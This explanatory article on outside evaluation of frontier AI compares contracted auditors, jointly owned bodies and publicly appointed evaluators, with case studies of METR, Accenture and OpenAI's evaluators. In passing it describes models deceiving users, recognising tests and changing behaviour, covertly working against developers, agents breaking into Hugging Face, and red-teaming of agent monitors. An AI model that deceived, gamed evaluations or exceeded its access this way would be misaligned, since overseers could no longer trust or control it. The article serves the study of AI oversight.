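# Third-party evaluation bodies for frontier AI: contracted auditors and jointly owned bodies

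## How frontier AI evaluation is organised, and what owning an evaluator means

Third-party evaluation of frontier AI means that an organisation other than the developer tests an advanced AI model or inspects the developer's safety practices. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They run their own safety tests, and for years those tests were nearly all the evidence outsiders had. Since 2022, a small field of outside evaluators has emerged, made up of nonprofits, some companies and government offices.

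It is not settled who should control these evaluators. A contracted auditor is a separate organisation that a developer hires under an agreement. A jointly owned body is an evaluator that several developers fund and govern together. Under other proposals, developers would neither pay nor appoint their evaluators.

### What evaluators examine

Many evaluations test for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a chemical weapon or break into a computer network. A recent example is DualChem, a test that the company Scale AI developed with the US government's evaluation centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses. Scale ran roughly 30 frontier models on it, and the best reached about 67% accuracy. The results also bear on safeguards,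 the measures that keep a model from giving dangerous help, because models answered most of the questions they flagged as open to misuse.

Evaluators also study a model's behaviour, checking whether it deceives its users or does things that nobody assigned to it. They can also examine the company, asking who can copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), who signs off a release, and how staff use models that the public never sees.

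*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the methods that the British government's AI Security Institute used in its first year. Automated question sets are the cheapest. A second AI model grades the answers using a marking scheme written by experts. In agent tests, the model gets software tools and a task with many steps, often to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. In red-teaming, human experts try to get harmful help from the model. Uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. The institute arranged these methods in tiers, starting with automated tests that take a few days. If the results are worrying, one to two weeks of manual work follow, then several weeks of full red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study. A developer that offers one week of testing therefore also limits which methods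 the evaluator can use.

The institute thought the science too young for anyone to certify a model as safe, and that caution still holds. A clean result means only that the evaluators found nothing with the time and access they had. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to know what results mean outside the settings of the test. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour. Mallen still sees fairly strong evidence that current systems are not gaming their tasks for the sake of long-term goals.

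### Testing a model and auditing a company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, evaluation and auditing in terms that much of the field can use. Verification confirms a specific claim, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. An audit does both against a standard, with access to non-public information, and covers the whole company. This wider scope matters because a model can do well on every test even if the company has poor defences against theft or managers who would release the model whatever the tests showed.

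In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist, and they knew of no explicit outside assessment of a developer's safety culture. The nearest thing was a review by METR, an evaluation nonprofit, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by two of its models. METR examined the company's method and evidence, including test results and descriptions of safeguards.

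A Redwood researcher who writes on the forum LessWrong as Buck distinguishes instead between generating facts and analysing evidence. METR does the first when it tests capabilities, and did the second when it reviewed the sabotage report using evidence that Anthropic had supplied. Buck finds it odd that people conflate the two, as he says *Frontier AI Auditing* does. He argues that they require different skills, and that developers themselves will probably have to report most of the facts that matter. But an analyst who cannot check any of those facts has to trust the developer, which is why Brundage and colleagues want the more demanding audits to take less on trust.

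Whoever is right about the division of labour, control of the evaluator matters more in an audit than in a test. Another team with the same access can, at least in principle, repeat a test. But when an audit judgement rests on confidential documents, readers cannot repeat it and have to trust the person who made it.

### From ARC Evals to the summer of 2026

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations. According to TIME, she founded ARC Evals alone that year within the Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit. It first tested whether a model could earn money, acquire computing power and copy itself. In December 2023 it became a separate organisation and took the name METR, for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. Apollo Research, which started in London in 2023, focuses on deception by models. Other specialists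 followed, such as SecureBio for biological risks. The field has stayed small, with a specialised workforce that Brundage and colleagues put at a few hundred people, including those in government institutes. In December 2025 eight organisations, including METR, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common standards.

Governments began setting up their own evaluators at the end of 2023. The British institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. The United States set up a counterpart, later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department. Both tested models before release, with the developers' consent, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that the developers then fixed. State evaluators can also draw on national security expertise that private ones lack.

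The two have since diverged in resources and standing. The US centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, as the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). A director appointed in April 2026 left within days, and the replacement resigned some months later. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

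This happened as demand for outside scrutiny rose. Over the summer of 2026, agents from OpenAI (AI systems that carry out long tasks without human prompting) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that a wave of admissions about similar incidents followed. On 29 September, executives of six companies signed a White House document that included a promise to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The promise was voluntary and did not specify what form this work should take. Anthropic had already announced an agreement with one outside evaluator in mid-September, and OpenAI announced agreements with four in November. The two companies and Google also plan a shared Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes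 as free of government oversight.

### The people who rely on the findings

An evaluation involves three parties: the developer, which holds the model and the documents; the evaluator, which examines them; and those who act on the result. The last group includes members of the public, governments deciding whether to regulate, insurers pricing policies, and businesses that want to build on the model. The developer and the evaluator usually have an agreement, which Brundage and colleagues describe as bespoke, confidential and rarely visible to regulators or the public. Those who act on the result usually have no contract covering the evaluation with either of them.

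A hospital that buys access to a model has a contract for the service, but probably nothing in that contract entitles it to a thorough safety test. If the evaluator needed twenty days and had only four, the hospital may never find out, and it could not demand more time if it did.

Brundage and colleagues point out that, without credible checks, a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one at lower cost. The careful developer therefore has a long-run interest in a strict evaluator. In the week before a launch, though, the same company wants a quick evaluation and a clean result. Arrangements for controlling evaluators are meant to protect the long-run interest from that pressure.

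### Five powers inside the word "independence"

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, call an evaluation independent when evaluators can use their own judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their resources. They distinguish authority over a test's design from authority over the computing power, data, funding and model access it needs. Different organisations often hold the two kinds of authority. In a joint exercise of government institutes in 2025, Kenya's institute built tasks on fraud and phishing, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and no record shows Kenya running a model. Across twelve African projects, evaluators with design authority alone never reached more than partial independence. The distinction is useful, although the sample is small and the result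 follows in part from the definition, which requires that evaluators be able to run and repeat their tests.

The dispute over contracted and jointly owned evaluators calls for a finer division, into five powers:

- governing the evaluator, which includes appointing its board and dismissing its head;
- paying it;
- selecting it for a particular job, and for the next one;
- granting it access to models, documents and staff;
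- deciding what it publishes.

METR shows that an evaluator can govern itself and still depend on developers for access. NPR reports that, by METR's own account, it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees beyond free use of their products. But developers choose whether to work with METR and what to let it see, and METR discloses that working with non-public models gives it a reason to keep relations cordial.

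Evaluators get different degrees of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model questions and read its answers. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the written reasoning that precedes an answer, and white-box access includes the weights. These levels do not cover training data, source code or company records. Brundage and colleagues found that most outsiders got only black-box access, and time is often just as limited. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the model GPT-6 Astra before its release and received four; according to the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit the time it had. The choice of methods is not among the five powers because an evaluator may be formally free to choose its methods but lack the time to use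 them.

Paying an evaluator and choosing one are easy to confuse because the same company often does both. If all developers paid into a common fund, none would pay its evaluator directly, but each could still choose the evaluator it liked best unless the rules also changed who chooses. A public authority could also choose the evaluator and bill the developer.

Public evaluators have been no more reliable than private ones at publishing their findings. Private agreements often restrict what evaluators may disclose, but the US centre stopped publishing even though no developer's contract prevented it from doing so. The White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Moving an evaluator into government changes who can withhold its findings,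 but the public may be no better informed.

### Owning an organisation that has no owners

Shareholders in an ordinary company elect its directors, receive dividends and can sell their shares. A nonprofit has directors, and sometimes members who elect them, but no shareholders, and the law bars it from paying out its surplus to the people who control it. In that sense it has no owners. If several developers set up an evaluation body as a nonprofit, "jointly owned" can only mean that together they control its board and budget.

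Suppose three developers set up such a body with eleven directors. Its charter lets them name nine, and their yearly dues cover its costs. They hold no shares, yet together they can replace its head, narrow its remit or cut its spending. Suppose instead that they name only three of the eleven and that a statute fixes the dues. The legal form is the same and the money comes from the same companies, but they no longer control the body. A harder case falls between these two: the developers have no seats but decide each year whether to renew their contributions. The threat to stop paying may then give them much of the influence that votes would.

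The AI Evaluator Forum is an association with several members, but it is not a jointly owned body in this sense because its founders are evaluation and research organisations. A contracted auditor with its own board can still come under a developer's control through its budget alone if that developer is its only large client.

The table shows the usual arrangement for each form, though some agreements depart from it. The British and American government institutes only partly fit the last column, because public authorities govern and fund them but their access has depended on developers' consent. Evaluators licensed by a public authority, as some recent US laws and bills provide, may still have developers as paying clients.

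| Power | Contracted auditor | Jointly owned body | Publicly appointed evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governs the evaluator | Its own board or owners | A board that the developers control together | A public authority, or a board under public supervision |
| Pays | The developer, philanthropic donors, or both | The developers, through dues | Taxpayers, or the developers through a compulsory levy |
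| Selects it for a job | The developer under evaluation | The body itself, under rules that the developers agreed | A public authority |
| Grants access | The developer, as far as the agreement obliges it | Each developer, as far as the membership rules oblige it | The developer, under a legal duty where one exists and otherwise by consent |
| Decides on publication | Evaluator and developer, under the terms of their agreement | The body's board, under its rules | A public authority, within the limits of the law |

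## The case for independent evaluators hired under contract

The first argument for contracted auditors is that the science of evaluation is immature. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that no one has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and that developers do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Even good results on tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) are hard to interpret, because training may only have taught the model to do well on those tests.

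When methods are this uncertain, a single evaluator with a single approach could be wrong for a long time before anyone noticed. Several evaluators with different approaches will sometimes contradict each other, which shows outsiders where the evidence is weak. But this works only if they publish their evidence along with their conclusions, so that readers can judge between them.

Evaluation skills are spread across specialists such as SecureBio, Apollo Research and METR. A developer can hire each for what it does best and replace one that does poor work, so evaluators have to compete on skill. Brundage and colleagues argue that a private field of commercial and nonprofit auditors would end the reliance on companies "checking their own homework" without depending entirely on governments for expertise and speed. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, welcomed outside evaluators in September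 2026 but warned that a handful of entities should not control oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

Contracts are also quick to set up, because they need no new law and no agreement among competitors. In March 2026, months before any chief executive made a public promise on the subject, one METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer and reports that it uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

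The weak point of contracting is that a developer who can drop an evaluator for careless work can also drop one whose careful work embarrasses it. Whether contracting protects anyone therefore depends heavily on the contract's terms, and in 2026 evaluators and researchers began to write down what those terms should be.

### The Forum's five conditions

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar promise. Six days after Amodei's essay came an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They want every frontier developer to embed evaluators, on at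 least these conditions:

1. Independence. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. Frontier developers do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on what they find.
2. Differing viewpoints. Each developer embeds several organisations that cover different risks, and encourages them to report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
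3. Transparency. Evaluators disclose their methods, their findings, the access they had and the broader terms of the work. They can speak to the company's board without a filter. The company may redact only to protect a short list of interests, such as security and intellectual property, and only within a time limit.
4. Protection from retaliation. An unflattering conclusion does not expose evaluators to a hostile lawsuit, and they can be confident that their funding will continue.
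5. Access. Evaluators see what the company's own senior risk assessors see, apart from sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties, and can talk to staff one to one.

The first condition rules out a jointly owned body for this work, since the signatories insist that evaluators "should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies". They do allow a developer to pay its evaluator, as long as the fee does not depend on the findings. A fixed fee for one year meets that wording even if the developer alone decides whether to renew the contract, and an evaluator that hopes for renewal may soften its report. The fourth condition is meant to prevent this, but the signatories do not specify a funding mechanism that would do so.

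The letter's signatories point to a standard, AEF-1, as an example of terms that the field could adopt more widely. Transluce, METR and SecureBio were early users, and some of their staff or leaders signed the letter, so the letter partly sets out the terms on which evaluators would like to work. The public will sometimes want more than evaluators ask for, which is a reason to check those terms against the public's interests. The signatories regard embedded evaluation as an addition to public disclosure and wider access for researchers, not a replacement for either.

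### Levels of assurance

The Forum's conditions cover the relationship between the two parties, but not how much confidence a reader should place in a particular report. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate that confidence. Auditors need more access for higher levels and broader audits, which can include access to the model's internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and interviews with staff.

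At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues say the best current practice is at this level and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, the auditor needs more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and examines risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

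Auditors examining the company's systems and processes take less for granted at AAL-3 and still less at AAL-4. At AAL-4, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything significant. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, and Brundage and colleagues want developers and donors to fund the research needed to make them feasible.

Examining one area in depth does not by itself provide a higher level of assurance. An evaluator could spend months inside a developer with access to source code, study a single training run, and learn nothing about who can copy the model's weights. Because models and safeguards change within weeks, Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to state the assumptions behind each finding, and want the finding to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold.

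### Anthropic's agreements with Accenture and METR

On the day the Forum's letter appeared, Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluator would be Accenture, a consulting company with about 799,000 staff. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. It will red-team models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic conceded that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

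Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. CNBC (2026) reported that Anthropic cited the urgency of the task and said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic describes that money as building capacity for independent evaluation, while Accenture, in the joint press release, describes it more broadly as investment in AI safety. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how much Accenture will earn for evaluating Anthropic.

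The two companies were already in business together. In December 2025 they set up a joint business group to sell services built on Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture confirmed that the deal would run for three years but would not discuss its finances (Szkutak, 2025, *Anthropic and Accenture sign multi-year AI strategic partnership*). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* compares this relationship with the Forum's condition on other business. The two clearly conflict, because a damaging report on Claude could hurt Accenture's own sales even if the evaluation contract guaranteed its fee.

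Accenture has approximately 9,000 clients and took in about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, so losing one evaluation contract would not threaten its survival, though it might threaten a small specialist's. Its agreement with Anthropic is also non-exclusive. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers, and Anthropic expects developers to use several evaluators at once.

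Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced employee-like access for METR. The terms are much clearer than Accenture's. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require redactions within narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it does not reveal what was removed.

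Anthropic is developing three tiers for outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in this tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. In October, METR was the only evaluator in the highest tier (Infobae, *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026). Accenture had not reached that tier, although Anthropic had promised it employee-like access a month earlier.

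METR had to negotiate for these terms. Two people quoted in The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. An established evaluator can therefore get terms that a newcomer cannot, which weakens the claim that evaluators will compete on skill alone.

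### OpenAI's four evaluators

OpenAI divided the work among specialists. Its evaluators receive access to some of the resources that its own researchers use, depending on the evaluation. These can include source code, training data, monitoring systems, saved versions of a model from different points in its training, and conversations with the staff responsible. ITPro gives the scope of each agreement:

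- Apollo Research examines selected models, some of them unreleased, to find out whether they could covertly work against their developers' intentions. If they could, Apollo assesses whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. It also sees training data, behaviour that OpenAI has flagged, and records of how the company intervened.
- METR carries out two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring. Both focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.
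- Transluce reviews the alignment tests that OpenAI itself runs after training, looking for gaps and possible improvements.
- Goodfire analyses models during training, to help with debugging and alignment. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish what it discovers.

This is close to the arrangement that supporters of contracting describe, with each of the four organisations asking a different question. Transluce's task is particularly useful to outsiders because it checks whether the company's own tests are any good. Goodfire's role is like a technical consultant's. Its work may well make the models safer, but an organisation that helps to debug a model is badly placed to evaluate it independently later.

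OpenAI called this a first phase and promised reports. ITPro does not say who is paying for the four agreements. METR accepts no money from AI companies, but it is unclear who pays the other three evaluators. In its earlier work with outside testers, OpenAI paid them in money or subsidised computing power and did not tie payment to the results, according to a summary by the marketing firm Stan Ventures. OpenAI told Reuters in October that it did not want the right to approve the full text of reports, according to The Indian Express. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. METR obtained more at Anthropic, where it can also dispute the reasons for redactions.

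The table compares these arrangements with the Forum's conditions. "Not reported" means neither the companies' announcements nor the press coverage discussed here shows whether an arrangement meets a condition.

| Forum's condition | Anthropic and Accenture | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ownership or governance by developers | Accenture is a separate listed company | METR is a self-governing nonprofit | Separate organisations; investors not reported |
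| No other significant business | Not met: joint business group since 2025 | Met, apart from free use of products | Not reported |
| No payment that depends on findings | Anthropic pays; fee terms not reported | Met: METR uses its own funds | Met for METR; not reported for the others |
| Several evaluators with different skills | Met: the agreement is non-exclusive | Met: SecureBio and Accenture also have agreements | Met: four specialists |
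| Freedom to publish, with narrow redactions | Unsettled in September 2026 | Largely met: no veto, and METR can dispute redactions | Reports promised; exact terms not reported |
| Protection from retaliation | Not reported | Not reported, though donors provide the funding | Not reported |
| Access equal to senior risk staff | Promised, but not in the top tier by October | Largely met, except for model architecture | Partial: varies with each evaluation |

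METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest to meeting the conditions, and Accenture's, the only one a developer is known to pay for, is furthest from meeting them. Three arrangements are too few to show that payment explains the difference, especially since METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year and Accenture's terms were still under discussion. Least is known about protection from retaliation, which an evaluator would need most after a bad finding.

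### Who pays the evaluators

Besides fees from developers, evaluators can be funded by donations or their own capital. METR relies on donors. By August 2026 it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to METR, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. Anthropic said that nonprofit evaluators would pilot parts of embedded evaluation with "their own funding", which in METR's case meant money that donors had already given. A commercial evaluator's own funds come from shareholders or investors. Vals AI, which tests models on industry tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August, and Accenture's planned billion would also be its own capital. Investors expect a return, and much of it may have to come from developers as customers.

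After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two METR employees and a contractor investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research. METR is funded by donors and took no payment from OpenAI, so it could publish an unwelcome conclusion without losing a fee. Readers therefore had one less reason to doubt its findings.

OpenAI still controlled what the investigators could access. Charnock and colleagues report that they spent six days on site, could not query the model involved, and had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. Because the incident was so large, they also had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis. With more money, METR could have hired more analysts, but it could not have bought access to the model.

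A developer can also influence what an evaluator publishes under an unpaid agreement. Tom's Guide reports that METR worked under such an agreement when it assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, and disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final version. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, and the case shows that agreements need separate clauses for payment and editorial control.

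Donors may have interests of their own. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives, but this addresses only part of the concern, because an evaluator may share friends, beliefs or donors' social circles with the people it examines without taking money from their employer. Disclosing major donors would let readers judge for themselves, and the Forum's first condition, on conflicts of interest, could reasonably cover such disclosure.

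Scale is a harder problem for this model. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and six of them now work at one developer. Donors would have to give far more than they do now to support a team of that size at every frontier developer for every major risk. This is partly why some supporters of contracting accept developers' money, even though they know that payment by the audited party can bias an auditor.

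### The clauses of an embedded assessment

Charnock and colleagues list four kinds of terms that the parties should agree before an embedded assessment starts.

Access rights come first. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators see what employees doing similar risk assessments see, or what senior alignment researchers see. Evaluators should also get anything else they request unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing. The developer has to justify refusals because an evaluator new to the company will not know at the outset which documents matter. In October METR proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff. Employees may otherwise hesitate to speak, especially after OpenAI dismissed three people. Two of them believed they were dismissed for their contacts with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

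Security and information-handling terms protect the developer. Evaluators on site are likely to come across trade secrets, sometimes by accident. Developers can vet them, supervise their activity, keep them away from unrelated work, and limit what they take out of the building. They can also require a cooling-off period before an evaluator goes to work for a competitor. The concern about security is reasonable because evaluators can themselves be attacked. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and tried unsuccessfully to reach its internal data in May. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. Working on site reduces this risk because the most sensitive material never has to leave the developer's systems.

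The same terms can also be used to hinder the evaluation. Developers and evaluators have discussed having company employees observe embedded teams as they work, according to The Indian Express. An observer may stop someone from copying a trade secret, but would also learn which problems the evaluators were pursuing and which colleagues had been frank with them. Exempting private interviews from observation would keep the observer from learning who had been frank.

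The contract's independence terms determine who controls the report. Charnock and colleagues would give the developer an advance copy and a narrow right to redact, while the evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether the redacted passages matter to its conclusions. Detailed reports would appear at least quarterly, and the developer would then publish the recommendations it intends to adopt and a plan for adopting them. But information about how a model works can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of its danger. Developers' existing contracts can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without consent. If "confidential" is defined broadly, such a clause could cover most of the information that makes an embedded assessment useful.

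Legal protections matter to both sides. Evaluators need assurance that a developer will not sue them for a critical finding reached in good faith. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments create safe harbours, which would exempt auditors from liability if they follow established good practice. Developers worry that evidence of wrongdoing found by evaluators will end up in court. The same week that OpenAI's agreements made the news, California sued the company, citing 80 incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a loss of control. In such a case, a court might order an evaluator to hand over its notes. The parties can agree in advance how the evaluator would respond to an order and whom it would notify, though a contract cannot prevent the order itself.

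Negotiating all this takes time, and Charnock and colleagues suggest standard templates to speed it up. Templates would also make it easier to notice when a developer had insisted on unusual terms.

### Changing evaluators

An evaluator that stays for years may grow close to the developer, and one remedy is to rotate evaluators after a fixed term. A new evaluator has no earlier verdict to defend, and if its contract cannot be renewed, it cannot win a renewal by pleasing the developer.

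Rotating evaluators means losing what they have learned about a developer's systems. Charnock and colleagues claim that embedded assessments allow a faster response after an incident, because the evaluators already know the systems. They also recommend continuous assessment, so that evaluators can check whether earlier fixes still work. A new evaluator has to learn the systems from scratch and depends on the developer's staff to explain them. At Anthropic, a new evaluator might also have less freedom to publish, since the company reserves the right to approve reports by firms it has not worked with before. With frequent rotation, Anthropic's evaluators could always need its permission to publish.

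The small number of qualified organisations makes rotation harder still. Suppose three developers each employ one alignment evaluator, only three firms can do the work, and a firm must wait a year before working for a competing developer. If all three contracts end together, no developer has an alignment evaluator for the following year. If the contracts last three years and end a year apart, a fourth firm would be enough to fill every gap. A field this small could therefore support slow, staggered rotation long before it had enough firms for annual changes.

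Developers have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A bar on whole organisations would prevent METR from serving both Anthropic and OpenAI, while a bar only on individuals would let METR send separate teams, though it would have to keep the teams' information separate. Rotating individuals within an organisation would preserve more knowledge than replacing the organisation, but the organisation would still want to keep the contract.

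Rotating evaluators protects their independence only if the dates are fixed in advance. A developer that can end a contract at any time could present a dismissal as a routine rotation. Hiring several evaluators with overlapping terms would reduce the damage, since those who remained could tell the public what the dismissed evaluator had been working on.

### The White House deadline

A law can require an audit and still let the developer choose the auditor. Illinois' SB 315, for example, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the act. The White House accord of September 2026 relies only on the companies' promises, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

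On 3 December members of his AI task force met representatives of the six signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026), the companies promised to have an outside auditor under contract and a team of their own to monitor the safety of their models by 31 December 2026. They were also to announce, by the same date, a process for controls that keep models from entering digital systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for these controls were due by 31 January 2027, and each company would aim to have an independent committee of its board meet by then to review its compliance.

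Anthropic and OpenAI had named their evaluators before the meeting, and both linked the agreements to the accord. It is less clear whether those agreements amount to hiring an external auditor. METR takes no fee, and most of OpenAI's evaluators are studying particular models or tests, which is narrower than an audit as Brundage and colleagues define it. The commitments that CNA lists set no minimum for access, publication or independence. A signatory could therefore meet the December deadline by hiring a firm that already sells the signatory's products and giving that firm a few days with one model.

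## The case for a body that the developers own together

If the developers shared one evaluator under common rules, no company could meet the White House deadline by hiring a friendly firm for a few days of testing. This could also suit the developers, because a company that tests carefully may fall behind rivals that don't. Suppose three companies are about to release similar models. One allows its evaluator 20 days and another allows four, so the careful company reaches the market 16 days later. All three might prefer that everyone allow 20 days, but none wants to do so alone.

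Contracts between one developer and one evaluator cannot solve this problem, however good their terms. The developers would have to agree on a minimum and have someone check that each kept to it. An organisation that did this for them would already be a simple jointly owned body.

### What developers gain by pooling

Good tests are expensive to build and much cheaper to run again. Suppose a test of whether a model can break into a company's network costs $20 million to build and $1 million per run. Three developers would spend $63 million if each commissioned its own test, but only $23 million if they shared one, and they could put the savings into tests that none of them would have bought alone. A contracted evaluator could also reuse its test across clients, but it would have to spend the $20 million before it knew whether any developer would hire it.

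Sharing a test also makes the results comparable. At present, one evaluator may spend four days questioning a model from outside while another spends weeks inside a different company, so a hospital choosing between the two models learns little by comparing the reports. A common evaluator could give every model the same tasks, software tools and time. If it found a way round one company's safeguards, it could try the same method on the others right away. But a mistake in the common test would affect every result.

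In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy seek these benefits without letting developers control the evaluator. Developers would pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through the engineering organisation MLCommons, while institutions with a record of serving the public interest would run the evaluations. Only money from outside the industry would fund defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. If that division is workable, cost and comparability are reasons to share tools, but shared ownership of the evaluator needs a separate justification.

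Secrecy might be one such reason, because a single body could have one set of vetted staff and one heavily defended computer system. Today each specialist has to protect itself, and attackers have already stolen an access key from METR. But Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every frontier developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. A single theft could expose all the developers. Each member would also have to trust the body to keep its secrets from directors appointed by its rivals. Embedded evaluators avoid much of this risk, whoever owns them.

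A jointly owned body could also hire people who have built frontier models, or borrow them from its members. Most of these people work for companies, and the US government's centre can hardly match what companies pay. Borrowed staff would know where problems tend to go unnoticed, but they might hesitate to embarrass an employer they expected to return to. Nguyen and colleagues also want companies to lend technical staff, but to build shared tools. They also want conflict-of-interest rules that make evaluation a career in its own right.

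Protection from dismissal is the advantage of joint ownership that is hardest to match by contract. A developer can drop a contracted auditor on its own. In a body that three developers govern by majority vote, an angry member needs a rival's support to replace the head, and rivals have little reason to spare a competitor an embarrassing report. This protection fails if all three dislike the same test, for instance because it would delay all their releases. It is also weaker if members can resign, since a member that pays a third of the budget would take that money with it. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore put several years of funding and access to models, including those used only internally, into the same agreement, so that a developer could not quietly withdraw its funding or access.

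### The Hassabis proposal

Demis Hassabis proposed the best-known plan for an industry-funded body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026, when he was chief executive of Google DeepMind. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist in August, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026). He had prepared the plan for months and discussed it with virtually every major AI developer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog*.

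Developers had a practical reason to consider a standing body with known tests, since it would make government decisions to freeze or release models more predictable. In June the US government had used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

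Under the proposal, the body would set benchmarks and update them regularly. Any model that scored above the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were public. Weaker models would be exempt. The body would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for attempts to deceive people or get round safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories would take part where national security was at stake. The body would consult developers about the tests at first, but would later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It would also encourage outside auditors to help with the assessments, so contracted specialists could still have a role.

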